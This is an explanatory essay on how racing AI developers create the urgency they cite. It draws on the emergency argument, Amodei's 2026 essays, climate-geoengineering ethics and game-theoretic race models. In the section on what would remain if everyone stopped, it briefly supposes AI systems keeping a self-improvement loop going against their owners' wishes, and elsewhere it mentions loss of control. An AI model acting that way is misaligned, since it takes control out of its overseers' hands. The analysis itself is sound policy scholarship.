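# Self-generated urgency: when racing AI developers create the emergency they cite

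## What does it mean to create the emergency one cites?

Self-generated urgency is time pressure caused wholly or partly by the conduct of the people who cite it. For example, two newspapers might rush the same unconfirmed story into print, each because the other might print it first. The development of advanced artificial intelligence may be a more serious case. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models of their time and are usually called frontier developers. Some of their leaders have warned for years that the technology could do enormous harm, but they have kept building it quickly. When critics ask why, a common answer is that others are building it too and there isn't time to wait. Each company that gives this answer is also one of the competitors the others are citing.

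In an AI race, developers or states speed up AI work because they fear others will get there first. A claim of urgency in such a race can be accurate because the people making it created the urgency.

The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein, in *Emergency Claims and Democratic Action* (2015), treats an emergency claim as something that particular actors put to particular audiences, who then accept, ignore or reject it. She distinguishes emergencies from catastrophes by timing, since in a catastrophe the bad outcome has already happened, while in an emergency there is still something to do. That helps explain why people use the word to direct attention and resources and to justify exceptions to normal rules, as Rubenstein writes of her project *The Politics of Emergency Claim-Making*.

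### The emergency argument

An emergency argument is an argument that a grave and near danger justifies an action that would otherwise be wrong or reckless. It has four premises and a conclusion.

1. **Danger.** Something very bad will happen, or probably will, if things go on as they are.
2. **Deadline.** The chance to prevent it closes soon.
3. **Remedy.** A certain action, in time, will avert the danger or make it much less likely.
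4. **No better option.** Every alternative fails, comes too late or costs more.
5. **Conclusion.** Therefore someone should take that action now, even though it would be wrong or reckless in calmer times.

The deadline matters more to the argument than its one line suggests. Without it, the other premises would support an inquiry, a small trial, or waiting for better information. The deadline also leaves little time to look for alternatives, so people tend to accept the premise that there is no better option on less evidence than they would ask for elsewhere.

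There is also a gap just before the conclusion. The best option available might still be one that nobody may take. This worry comes up, for instance, in the debate over climate emergencies, where Svoboda, in *Geoengineering, Agent-Regret, and the Lesser of Two Evils Argument*, discusses the objection that such an emergency could be a genuine moral dilemma, with every option impermissible, including the best. (He also points out the price of saying so: the existence of genuine dilemmas is controversial, and the objection may leave people without guidance just when they need it.)

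### A developer's version

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a fairly complete example of this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Most of the essay is about dangers, but near the end he calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. He adds that if all the companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going. He does not see how anyone could convince those countries to stop, given the technology's economic and military value and the lack of any meaningful way to enforce a deal.

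That passage supplies the no-better-option premise, and the others come mainly from elsewhere in the essay. The danger that matters most here is that an authoritarian state, with the Chinese Communist Party first on Amodei's list, will use AI to make repression at home permanent and to overpower other countries. The deadline rests on the beliefs that AI more capable than any human may be only one to two years away, and that each generation of AI can help design the next, so whoever leads when this loop takes hold may pull away and be very hard to catch. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. His remedy is for democracies to build powerful AI first.

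Amodei's conclusion is milder than "fundamentally untenable" might suggest. He wants democracies to deny China chips and chip-making equipment for a few years and to "spend" the resulting buffer on building AI more carefully, while still moving fast enough to beat the autocracies comfortably. He would leave the race between companies within democracies to industry standards and regulation. He acknowledges that taking time to build AI that does not itself threaten humanity is "in genuine tension" with the need to stay ahead. He also includes AI companies on his list of actors to worry about, which he calls "somewhat awkward" for someone in his job.

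The steps about stopping are almost entirely predictions about what people will do, rather than machines: other companies will build, and other governments will continue. A speaker at OpenAI counts Anthropic among those other companies, and a speaker in Beijing counts the United States among those other governments.

Some of Amodei's wording counts against this reading. He writes that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it can almost be said to "emerge spontaneously" from data and computation, and that its creation was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor, or even from the control of fire. If so, nobody creates the urgency, and developers can only respond to it. But two paragraphs later he says the obstacle to restraint is money, "literally trillions of dollars per year", and calls the result a trap. Money explains the lack of restraint only through people's motives,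 and those must include the developers' own.

### Two laboratories

In a hypothetical case, two laboratories, Alder and Birch, each plan to release a powerful system in month 36, after 24 months of building and 12 of safety testing. Each is content with that date as long as the other keeps to it. Each also thinks coming second would be a disaster, perhaps not only for itself, because it trusts its own caution more than its rival's.

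Alder's director hears a false rumour that Birch will be ready in month 30. She has no way to check it, so she cuts testing to five months and aims for month 29. Birch's director finds out, cuts his testing to four months and aims for month 28. Alder moves to month 27, Birch to 26, and so on until both laboratories release untested systems in month 24.

After that opening mistake, a director who tells the board that the rival will finish first unless they hurry is telling the truth, and could produce documents to prove it. By the end, the work has moved even faster than the false rumour claimed, and either director can truthfully add that a laboratory that kept to the original plan would have lost by a year. Nothing outside the two laboratories has changed, so they created the deadline themselves. They also created much of the danger, by cutting the year of testing in the original plan.

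The pattern also appears outside the invented example. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes one's opponents more likely to race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) report that people in a laboratory game turned to unsafe choices when they fell behind.

If another laboratory, Cedar, will release in month 26 whatever anyone else does, Alder and Birch would have to give up ten of their twelve months of testing just to match its date. They lose only the other two months because they are reacting to each other. Urgency can therefore be partly self-generated, and the degree matters a great deal. A real developer who says that others would build the technology anyway is claiming that a laboratory like Cedar exists. That may well be true, but Birch looked exactly like Cedar to Alder's director, who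 saw only a rival with an early release date.

### Whose urgency?

How much of the urgency is self-generated depends on who cites it. A single company, the companies as a group, and a state can each say that there is no time, but each has created a different share of the pressure.

Most of the pressure on any one company comes from rivals it does not control. The company creates its own urgency only to the extent that its speed affects theirs, which may be hardly at all for a small laggard and quite a lot for a leader. Amodei (2026) concedes the point about leaders in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing in November that a leading company has more influence in moving others towards safer practice, but "being ahead also accelerates the field".

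As a group, the companies create much more of their own urgency than any one of them does individually. Some of the pressure comes from investors and foreign competitors, but the rest comes from the companies' competition with each other. Yet the group can't act as a single company can, because nobody speaks for it and it slows down only if its members agree. Amodei (2026) noted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some forms of agreement would be legally difficult without government support. The companies can therefore create a deadline together that none of them could remove alone.

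Unlike a company, a state can bind every developer on its territory, control exports and negotiate with the state it fears. It also faces a rival that watches and reacts, so two governments can repeat the story of Alder and Birch with larger stakes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how this could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. According to the same paper, critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

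Arguments for urgency often shift from one actor to another partway through. Amodei's January passage begins with one company, widens to all the companies in democracies and ends with authoritarian states. The claim about states does not settle what the company should do, though a reader can come away feeling that it does. Even if democracies must stay ahead of China, it does not follow that Anthropic must stay ahead of OpenAI, or either of them ahead of Google. A developer needs a further argument for that, such as the one that leaders pull others towards safer practice, and that argument needs its own evidence.

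### Going faster, or slowing everyone down

Two people can agree about the danger and the deadline but disagree about the remedy and about which alternatives exist. One may conclude that her side must go faster to arrive first, and the other that everyone must slow down to push the deadline back.

Amodei's writings of 2026 draw on both conclusions. In a June essay, he cited the speed of AI progress in calling for both mandatory testing of frontier models, with a government power to block their release, and a coalition of democracies that would keep chips from its adversaries. By September he wanted the industry to slow its pace, yet in November he still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". These positions can be compatible if democracies as a bloc stay ahead while the companies inside them slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*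 reports the condition that connects the two goals: no slowdown may let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies.

Governments did not welcome the proposal to slow down while staying ahead. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter commentary by Alberto, reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Such a proposal can look like another competitive move to those who are behind in the race.

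A developer who hurries brings the deadline nearer for its rivals, which strengthens later arguments for hurrying. If a developer slows down and others follow, the deadline moves back and the case for slowing down weakens. Self-generation is therefore mainly a problem for the argument to go faster. It is also a problem for the argument to slow down when whoever makes it keeps up the pace because nobody else has agreed yet.

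### Truth, justification and what follows

People arguing about developers' warnings tend to confuse three questions: whether the claim is true, whether the developer making it may use it as a justification, and whether the recommended action follows from it.

Whether the claim is true depends on the danger and the deadline, regardless of who is to blame for them. Judging it therefore requires evidence about what AI systems can do and how fast rivals are moving. Rubenstein observes that people often regard drunk-driving crashes and extreme-sport accidents as emergencies even when the victims brought them on themselves. Likewise, month 28 is a real deadline for Alder once Birch has set it.

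Whether this speaker may use the claim depends on her part in making it true. Alder's director can certainly tell her board that Birch will finish in month 28. It is harder to justify giving the public the same fact as her excuse for cutting tests, because Birch chose month 28 because of her. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, makes a related objection to Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees that a commercial race to the bottom makes the risks worse, and he grants for the sake of argument that the concern is genuine. But he objects that Amodei's company is currently winning that race, and he doubts that the industry should police itself.

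Journalists had made a related complaint about the January essay. Quartz described a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, argued that the essay worked partly as marketing, because Anthropic's safety work also makes its products more attractive to businesses, but added that this did not make Amodei insincere. Having a financial interest in a claim is a different problem from helping to cause the emergency it describes. The interest gives an audience reason to check the claim more carefully before believing it, but the causal role would remain even if the claim proved true.

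An emergency justifies an action only if the action would help, no better alternative is available, and the best available action is also permissible. An argument can fail these conditions even if the speaker did nothing to cause the emergency. Alder's director might be right about month 28 and still have better options than cutting her tests. She could show Birch her schedule, or ask a regulator to set a minimum testing period for both laboratories. And if she fears the release of an unsafe system, cutting tests may make that more likely.

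The answers can differ within a single story. When Alder's director first cited Birch's date, the claim was false, and she had done nothing to make it true. By month 28 it was true, partly because of what she had done. If Cedar had been her only rival, the claim would have been true without her involvement, but giving up ten months of testing might still have been wrong. It remains unclear which of these situations a given frontier developer is in, and how much it should matter that a speaker helped make her own premise true.

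## How does a climate emergency differ from an AI race?

An AI race depends on what developers believe about their rivals, while carbon dioxide warms the planet whatever anyone believes. But people put the carbon dioxide there and are still adding to it, so the climate emergency is also self-generated. Philosophers who write about climate policy have already argued at length about emergencies of this kind. One well-known argument for preparing to engineer the climate rests, like the AI developers' argument, on a prediction that people will not do the better thing.

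### A last resort for the climate

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, usually with particles released in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. In SRM360's *Different Takes*, a 2026 collection of researchers' reflections, the political scientist Ina Möller traces the idea to advisers of the US president in 1965, and the atmospheric scientist Mark Lawrence recalls that many of his colleagues still felt a taboo on studying it decades later. Paul Crutzen (2006) did the most to break the taboo, with *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections*. People listened to him because he had shared a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone.

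Crutzen started from the problem that cleaning up air pollution would add to global warming. Burning fossil fuels releases carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and sulfur dioxide, some of which turns into tiny particles that cool it by reflecting sunlight. The same particles are harmful to breathe. He cited a World Health Organization estimate of more than 500,000 premature deaths a year from particle pollution, so governments had good reason to cut sulfur emissions. But he and a colleague had estimated that particles were cancelling 25 to 65 percent of greenhouse warming.

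He proposed putting a small amount of sulfur into the stratosphere. Particles there last one or two years, compared with about a week near the ground, so a few percent of the sulfur can do about the same cooling. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, it threw about 10 million tonnes of sulfur into the stratosphere, and the Earth's surface cooled by an average of 0.5 °C in the following year.

Crutzen used the eruption to work out how much sulfur his scheme would need. About 6 million tonnes were still aloft after six months, and other scientists had calculated that they cut the heating of the planet by 4.5 watts per square metre, or 0.75 watts for each million tonnes. He expected the loss of all the particles in the lower atmosphere to add 1.4 watts of heating per square metre. Offsetting that would take about 1.9 million tonnes, which he estimated would cost $25 billion to $50 billion a year.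 Offsetting the 4 watts from a doubling of carbon dioxide would take about 5.3 million tonnes.

He did not want anyone to do this soon. He called for models first and then small tests, and he thought governments should use the method only if it had proven net advantages and the climate was warming rapidly. He also warned them not to treat it as an excuse for weak climate policy. He wrote that the best outcome would be to cut emissions enough that the sulfur release was never needed, but that this looked like "a pious wish". So far he has been right. SRM360 reports that carbon dioxide emissions reached a record in 2025, more than 25 percent above their level in the year of his essay. Lawrence adds that later research supports the view that the method could cool the planet by a degree or more, though its effects on particular regions, rainfall and the ozone layer remain quite uncertain.

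### The "Arm the Future" argument

In *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (2010), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner reconstructs the reasoning behind such proposals as a nine-step argument, which he calls the "Arm the Future" argument. The steps are roughly as follows.

1. Cutting global emissions is by far the best way to deal with climate change.
2. There has been little progress on it in the last fifteen years or so.
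3. There is little reason to expect that to change in the near future.
4. Without very substantial progress soon, people may at some point, probably fifty years or more from now, face a choice between allowing a catastrophe and engineering the climate.
5. Both options are bad.
6. Engineering the climate is less bad.
7. So anyone who has to choose between them should choose to engineer the climate.
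8. Without serious research soon, that choice will not be available when it is needed.
9. So serious research should start now.

This is a lesser-evil argument, meaning an argument for a bad option on the ground that the only alternative is worse. It is also an unusual emergency argument, because the emergency is decades away and only the preparation is urgent.

The prediction in the third step is about the conduct of the people who are supposed to accept the conclusion. A government that accepts it is predicting its own failure and planning around it. Amodei's claim that nobody can stop AI is partly similar, but he calls a full stop undesirable as well as infeasible, so he would not agree that stopping is by far the best course. He might agree to something close to that about a slower pace, which he says he wants.

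### Objections to arming the future

Gardiner is wary of emergency arguments in general, because people who claim to be in exceptional circumstances usually want an exemption from the normal rules, and everyone is sometimes tempted to seek one. He thinks the temptation is especially strong with climate, because the affluent people alive today benefit from burning fuel while most of the harm falls on people who are poor or not yet born. The affluent will therefore tend to be less critical of arguments that let them continue, which he calls moral corruption.

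His first worry is that research could help cause the failure it prepares for. Anyone who makes the argument as stated above assumes that research won't change the chance of a catastrophe. But if voters and politicians come to believe that a cheap rescue is coming, they may feel less pressure to cut emissions, and the plan becomes what he calls "a self-fulfilling prophecy". He adds that large projects, once begun, tend to be completed, partly because people want to justify what they have spent and partly because the projects create institutions whose job is to promote them. Something like this may now be happening. Several start-ups claim to be developing the technology, according to Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*.

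Hamilton (2011), in *Ethical Anxieties About Geoengineering*, thought it "virtually certain" that geoengineering research would weaken the incentive to cut emissions, and he criticised the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, for treating the effect as uncertain and possibly even the reverse. Research could strengthen the incentive, though, because a country that fears its neighbours will engineer the climate on their own may cut emissions to make that less likely. By Gardiner's figures, emissions rose by almost 30 percent between 1990 and 2005, when hardly anyone took geoengineering seriously, and by a little over 25 percent in the roughly twenty years since. Governments evidently failed to act even without the prospect of a technical fix. Hamilton's worry is plausible, but these totals can't show how much difference research has made.

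Preparing for an emergency contributes to it much more directly in AI than in climate. A scientist who models particles in the stratosphere could worsen warming only indirectly, if politicians relaxed their efforts to cut emissions as a result. A developer who prepares for a rival's powerful system by building one adds to the danger directly and gives the rival another reason to hurry.

Gardiner also argues that an expected emergency leaves options that a present one does not. Someone who sees a small child drowning in a pond shouldn't stop to ask how the child got there, but someone who expects that a child might fall in can build a low wall. Similarly, a government that fears a climate catastrophe in fifty years could fund a crash programme for very cheap clean energy. To help people who may face the catastrophe anyway, it could stockpile solar panels for emergency use or set up an international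 programme for climate refugees. So someone could accept that engineering the climate would be the lesser evil once the catastrophe arrived, without accepting that research into it is the best thing to do now.

He offers a parallel argument. Climate chaos might one day force a family to choose between starving and fighting for survival, and fighting is less bad. Families that have not prepared will be unable to fight, so parents should take their children out of school now and train them in combat. Each step resembles one in the "Arm the Future" argument, yet most people would think the family was evading its responsibilities.

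### Emergencies of one's own making

Gardiner's objection to the word "we" matters most for AI. People who make the argument say that we may one day face a terrible choice, but Gardiner points out that the present generation fails to cut emissions and a later one has to choose. He sees an important moral difference between preparing for an emergency and preparing for one "brought about by one's own moral failure".

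A climate emergency differs from an AI race partly in what the people at fault owe. Someone who wrongly puts others in a terrible position usually can't just offer them an evil way out. She should help them find a better one, and compensate them if the way out is burdensome. So Gardiner thinks that even if the case for geoengineering research were sound, the present generation would owe much more than research, such as a very large compensation fund. It might even have to take the graver risks itself, by trying geoengineering on its own climate instead of leaving the experiment to its descendants.

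The debt grows when people fail on purpose because they expect someone else to step in. In a footnote, Gardiner imagines a young parent who lets her child climb into the pond and then doesn't save the child from drowning because she doesn't want to get her shoes muddy. She knows that an elderly stranger much further away will jump in, at the risk of a heart attack. The stranger faces a real emergency and may well be right to go in. But having a rescuer available doesn't relieve the parent of her own responsibility.

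He also doubts the pessimism on which the argument depends. If political inertia really does rule out emission cuts, clean energy, help for refugees and compensation, it is hard to see why a modest research programme should fare any better. It is also strange to appeal to people's duty to fund the least demanding option if they are refusing every better one.

### Two replies

Gardiner also raises the possibility that someone who rightly chooses the lesser evil may still stain the rest of her life. His example is Sophie, the mother in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, who must give up one of her two children to the Nazis or lose both. He suggests that putting other people in a position like hers is a special kind of wrong.

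Svoboda wants to keep the moral unease without concluding that every option is forbidden. He borrows the idea of agent-regret from the philosopher Bernard Williams. In Williams's example, a careful driver kills a child who has run into the road. She did nothing wrong, yet something would be missing if she regretted the death only as a bystander might. Svoboda thinks that people who engineer the climate as a last resort may likewise be doing what they ought to do, but that they should regret the failures that made it necessary and the harm it causes. He contrasts them with a "Satisfied Geoengineer", who picks the best available option and sees nothing further to think about.

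He also considers whether a climate emergency might be a self-imposed dilemma. Someone who promises the same evening to two friends will have to break a promise through her own fault. But this applies only if the people facing the dilemma created it, and with climate they often did not. One generation's emissions may commit a later generation to the collapse of an ice sheet. A small island state may face the loss of its territory after emitting almost nothing. If guilty and innocent countries acted together, it would be odd to say that the same deployment was wrong for some and right for the others.

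Freiman (2022), in *Picking Our Poison*, argues that if people truly have to choose between a climate catastrophe and less harmful geoengineering, they ought to choose geoengineering. Its possible unforeseen long-term effects don't rule it out, because a climate catastrophe might have them too. He also notes that geoengineering researchers need not have failed at anything. They may be campaigning for emission cuts while expecting to lose, in which case preparing a backup plan seems blameless.

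Freiman discusses compensation using a case from the philosopher Eric Mack, in which a person who is freezing to death may break into an empty cabin but must pay the owner afterwards. By analogy, those who benefit from geoengineering would owe something to those it harms. Gardiner would instead make whoever caused the emergency pay. Those who benefit from geoengineering and those who caused climate change are only partly the same people, so the choice between the two principles could change who owes a great deal of money.

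Both replies seem right about the moment of choice, because if only two options are left, past failures do not make the worse one better. But Gardiner's strongest objections are about the time before that moment, when people, including those at fault, can still prevent the emergency. Svoboda says he is not endorsing the lesser-evil argument as a whole, and Freiman's conclusion holds only if the choice is forced. The main disagreement is therefore about when a choice counts as forced, and critics have the same disagreement with AI developers who say they have no alternative.

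### What remains if everyone stops: the climate

People made both the climate emergency and the danger from an AI race, and in both cases the people best placed to reduce the danger say that others won't cooperate. A more useful comparison than origin is how much of each danger would remain if everyone stopped today.

Suppose that every country stopped emitting carbon dioxide tonight. The gas already in the air would stay there for a very long time. Gardiner gives several hundred years for a typical molecule, with 10 to 15 percent remaining after ten thousand years and 7 percent after a hundred thousand. (Strictly speaking, such figures describe the extra amount in the air. Individual molecules trade places with carbon in the oceans and in plants much sooner, but the surplus shrinks slowly.)

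Most climate models project that if emissions stopped, the surface temperature would stay close to its level at that time rather than rise for centuries, because two slow ocean processes would roughly cancel. The ocean would keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which would weaken the greenhouse effect a little each year and by itself cool the surface. But the ocean also slows surface warming by absorbing heat, and it would absorb less as its deeper water warmed.

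*Is There Warming in the Pipeline?* (MacDougall et al., 2020) compared 18 models of how temperature changes after carbon dioxide emissions stop. In the simulations, emissions stopped after a total of 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, somewhat more than humanity has released so far. Fifty years later, the temperature had fallen by an average of 0.07 °C. Individual models ranged from a fall of 0.36 °C to a rise of 0.29 °C, and some showed warming for much longer than fifty years. The best estimate for further warming from carbon dioxide is therefore close to zero, but temperatures could rise or fall, and a few tenths of a degree either way would matter.

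The answer also depends on which emissions stop. If everyone stopped burning fossil fuels, the cooling sulfur particles near the ground would be gone within weeks, and the warming they hide would appear. Crutzen cited a model in which fully clean air warmed most continents by 0.8 °C and the Arctic by 4 °C. Ending methane emissions would instead bring some cooling, because most methane breaks down within a couple of decades.

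Ending all emissions would prevent most future warming, but nearly all of the warming so far would remain, and it would be dangerous even at a steady temperature. Glaciers and ice sheets respond slowly, so the sea would keep rising for centuries, and an ice sheet that had passed a critical threshold could go on collapsing. Hamilton reports an assessment that even solar geoengineering could not undo some events of this kind, such as the loss of the Ross Ice Shelf in Antarctica.

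### What remains if everyone stops: AI

Now suppose that every developer in the world stopped training new AI systems tonight. Quite a lot would remain.

- **Released model weights.** The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers publish them. Copies then sit on computers around the world, and the developer can't call them back, although such models usually trail the best unreleased ones.
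- **Published methods.** Papers and code explain how to build systems much like today's, and thousands of engineers carry further knowledge in their heads.
- **Chips.** The data centres would still stand. Their owners could use them to run existing models, or to start training again on the day the agreement broke down.
- **Deployed systems.** Businesses and governments already rely on models that run on the developers' own servers. The developers could switch these off, but a halt to training wouldn't require it, and many customers would object.

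The systems that nobody has trained yet matter most for the emergency argument, because Amodei's deadline depends on them. If nobody trains them, the deadline disappears. A warm ocean goes on melting ice after emissions stop, but no physical process will train an AI system if developers stop.

If Alder and Birch, the invented laboratories from earlier, both halt in month 12, halfway through building, neither will have anything to release in month 24. The deadline that frightened both directors disappears the day they stop. If they had been two power companies that shut down their coal plants, the carbon dioxide they emitted over the previous twelve months would still be in the air.

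However, the test is about what would happen if everyone stopped, and no director can make that choice for everyone. If Cedar keeps going, the month 26 date doesn't change, just as the planet keeps warming if only one country stops its emissions.

The systems that remain could also become more dangerous without further training. People keep finding new uses for existing models, some of them criminal, and better software around a model can let it do things that its developer never saw it do. Claims of urgency about cyberattacks with today's models would therefore still be largely valid after a halt, unlike claims about who will first build something far more capable.

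The contrast with climate could also weaken over time. Crutzen worried that warming in the Arctic might release more carbon dioxide and methane, which would cause further warming whatever anyone then decided. Amodei's loop, in which AI helps build better AI, is a similar feedback. For now, companies can interrupt it because they own the chips and pay for the electricity it runs on. If AI systems could ever keep the loop going against their owners' wishes, developers could no longer remove the danger by stopping, and an AI emergency would be much more like a physical one.

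Each year of racing also adds to what would remain after a halt. Developers publish more methods, companies install more chips, and some release the weights of stronger models. A halt that would have ended the urgency in one year may no longer be enough a few years later. A developer who says it is too late to stop could then be right, partly because of what it released while stopping was still possible.

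### Who can stop, and how quickly

Hardly anyone can stop emitting carbon dioxide quickly. Greenhouse gases come from power stations, steelworks, farms and more than a billion vehicles, which people can't give up until they have substitutes. Crutzen estimated in 2006 that emissions would have to fall by 60 to 80 percent just to hold the concentration of carbon dioxide steady, and he said the necessary cuts would take decades. Even then the benefit comes slowly, because the temperature levels off only as emissions approach zero.

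The AI race is far easier to stop than climate change, in terms of how many people would have to act and how long they would need. Only a handful of companies train frontier AI, and a company can end a training run in a day. Stopping also has an immediate benefit, because an untrained system does no harm.

An AI race might be harder to keep stopped than carbon emissions. A country that has replaced its coal plants with cheaper solar power has little reason to go back. A developer that has halted still has its chips and knows its methods, and it can expect to gain more from restarting if its rivals stay idle. If factories kept making chips during the halt, development would then resume at a faster pace than ever before. Governments would therefore need some way to check on one another, and Amodei says he can't see this working with an authoritarian rival. He may be right, but people can work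 on trust and inspection, whereas no treaty can make the carbon dioxide already in the air leave sooner.

Solar geoengineering falls between the two, because it is easier to start than to stop. Crutzen counted it as an advantage that governments could end the scheme at short notice and the atmosphere would return to its earlier state within a few years. Gardiner replies that stopping could be the most dangerous moment of all. The sulfur would be gone within a few years, as Crutzen says, but the greenhouse gases whose warming it had masked would remain. If emissions had continued in the meantime, several degrees of warming could arrive very fast. People might also have come to depend on the sulfur by then.

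### Who cites the emergency

Most of the people who warn of a climate emergency aren't the ones who did the most to cause it. Hamilton observes that many of the scientists who support geoengineering research had pushed for emission cuts without success, so they see the failure to cut emissions as someone else's. He thinks the strongest moral case for geoengineering would belong to a country like the Maldives, which has contributed very little to warming and can't prevent it but could lose its territory to the sea.

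Hamilton predicted that governments and fossil fuel companies would avoid the emergency argument, because the worse they made the climate sound, the worse their own record would look. They would also have trouble claiming that geoengineering buys time for emission cuts, since they are delaying those cuts. That would leave them with the argument that geoengineering is cheaper. Hamilton also criticized Americans who said there was no point in cutting US emissions unless other large emitters did the same, comparing them to prisoners who complain of being trapped in an unlocked cell.

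AI developers have done the opposite of what he predicted for oil companies. Several of their leaders talk about the danger openly and often, perhaps because admitting it hurts them less. If an oil company declares a climate emergency, it gives everyone a reason to buy less oil. But when an AI developer declares an emergency and adds that the wrong people must not win the race, its supporters have a reason to back its next model.

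AI developers are also far more directly involved in causing the emergency they describe. Svoboda's main reason for denying that a climate emergency is self-imposed is that those who face it are often not those who caused it. A company that speeds up one year and cites its rivals' speed the next mostly can't use that defence. This is why G. A. Cohen's interpersonal test, which judges arguments by who is making them, applies so well to the AI race. The test applies better to a leading company than to a small latecomer, and it doesn't apply to the public, though the public would bear much of the harm.

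Gardiner's point about liability then applies more immediately to an AI race than to climate, because the people who helped set the deadline are still in charge and those they have endangered are alive now. If he is right about what the people at fault owe, a leading developer owes the public more than a promise to finish first. It should help find a way for everyone to slow down, and it should bear much of the cost.

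## How does competition produce the danger each competitor cites?

Alder and Birch started racing because of a false rumour, but two laboratories that knew everything about each other could still release untested systems. Whether they would depends on how much each gains by hurrying and how much a catastrophe would harm it. Researchers have built mathematical models of such races since 2016, and in most of them competition can create a danger that no competitor wants. The models differ on whether competitors slow down as the danger grows, which matters because AI developers cite the danger as a reason to keep going.

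### Two developers, two choices

The game below is a simplified version of the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026). Two developers are each trying to build a very powerful AI system, and each chooses to race or pause without knowing what the other will do. A developer that pauses finishes its safety work before release but keeps competing, so someone still wins when both pause.

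If the race ends safely, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser therefore gets nothing when W is 1 and as much as the winner when W is 0. If there is a catastrophe, both developers suffer a loss of C, whichever of them caused it.

If both developers pause, there is no catastrophe and each wins half the time. If only one races, it always wins, and if both race, each again wins half the time. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent whether one developer races or both do.

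Let W = 0.8, so a safe loser gets 0.2, and let C = 1. When both pause, each can expect the average of 1 and 0.2, which is 0.6. A lone racer can expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, and its rival can expect 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.08. When both race, each can expect 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.44. The same calculations with C = 4 give the lower half of the table.

| Cost of catastrophe | Developer's choice | Payoff if the rival pauses | Payoff if the rival races |
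|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | Pause | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| C = 1 | Race | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| C = 4 | Pause | 0.6 | −0.22 |
| C = 4 | Race | 0.5 | 0.14 |

When C is 1, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing gets it 0.8 rather than 0.6 if the rival pauses, and 0.44 rather than 0.08 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 0.44, although both would have preferred the 0.6 they would get if both paused, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone don't help, because a developer that fully believes its rival will pause still does better by racing.

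When C is 4, a developer whose rival pauses gets 0.6 by pausing too and only 0.5 by racing. But if the rival races, racing is still better. This is an assurance game, in which each player prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only from fear that the other will race. The outcome is now stable if both developers pause or if both race. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when C exceeds 3.

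Even then, with C at 4, a developer should pause only if it is at least 78 percent sure that its rival will too, because pausing gains it 0.1 if the rival pauses and loses it 0.36 if the rival races. With C at 10, it needs to be only 34 percent sure.

In both games, the 10 percent danger exists only because someone races. (This assumes that careful work removes all the danger, which nobody knows to be true.) Yet each developer can truthfully tell its board that pausing alone would leave the company worse off and would not make a catastrophe any less likely. The danger would still disappear if both paused.

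In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer would race even if its rival paused, so the rival's speed can't be its real reason for racing. In the assurance game, the rival's speed can be the real reason, because the developer would stop if it trusted the rival to stop too. A chief executive who says the company would gladly slow down if everyone else did is in effect claiming that the company is in an assurance game.

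### Which game is the AI race?

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, argues that the AI race is probably not the prisoner's dilemma people often call it. In the post's model, two sides choose whether to build superintelligence. Whoever builds it first either controls it and wins, or loses control and dooms everyone. If neither builds it, both get a payoff of zero. If the chance of doom is high enough, the game becomes a stag hunt, or assurance game.

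The worse doom is compared with winning, the less danger it takes for the sides to keep to an agreement not to build. A lone builder gains from building only if the chance of success times the value of winning exceeds the chance of doom times its harm. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the danger must be above 50 percent before either side would keep to the agreement. If doom is nine times as bad, 10 percent is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough. According to the post, several heads of AI companies have publicly put the danger at 10 percent or more, or at least refused to call it negligible, so cooperation should be possible by their own estimates.

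The worked game also has a danger of 10 percent, but there a catastrophe only has to be three times as bad as a win is good, compared with nine times in the post. The ratios differ because a joint pause in the worked game still ends with someone winning safely, while in the post's model both sides give up the prize for good. That is a larger sacrifice and makes cheating more tempting. A slowdown that leaves the prize available later may therefore be easier to keep than a permanent ban, although both would need a way to check compliance.

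One reader objected that decision-makers might value winning far more than the post supposes. A leader could believe that fast superintelligence would let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The objection is hard to dismiss because these games use the decision-makers' payoffs, which may be quite different from the public's.

### Leads and uncertainty

Models of this race go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model, each firm chooses how much speed to give up for safety, and the firm with the highest score wins. Cutting safety improves a firm's chance of winning but encourages its competitors to cut safety too. Every firm gets zero if there is a disaster, so in this model a disaster is never worse for a firm than losing and getting nothing.

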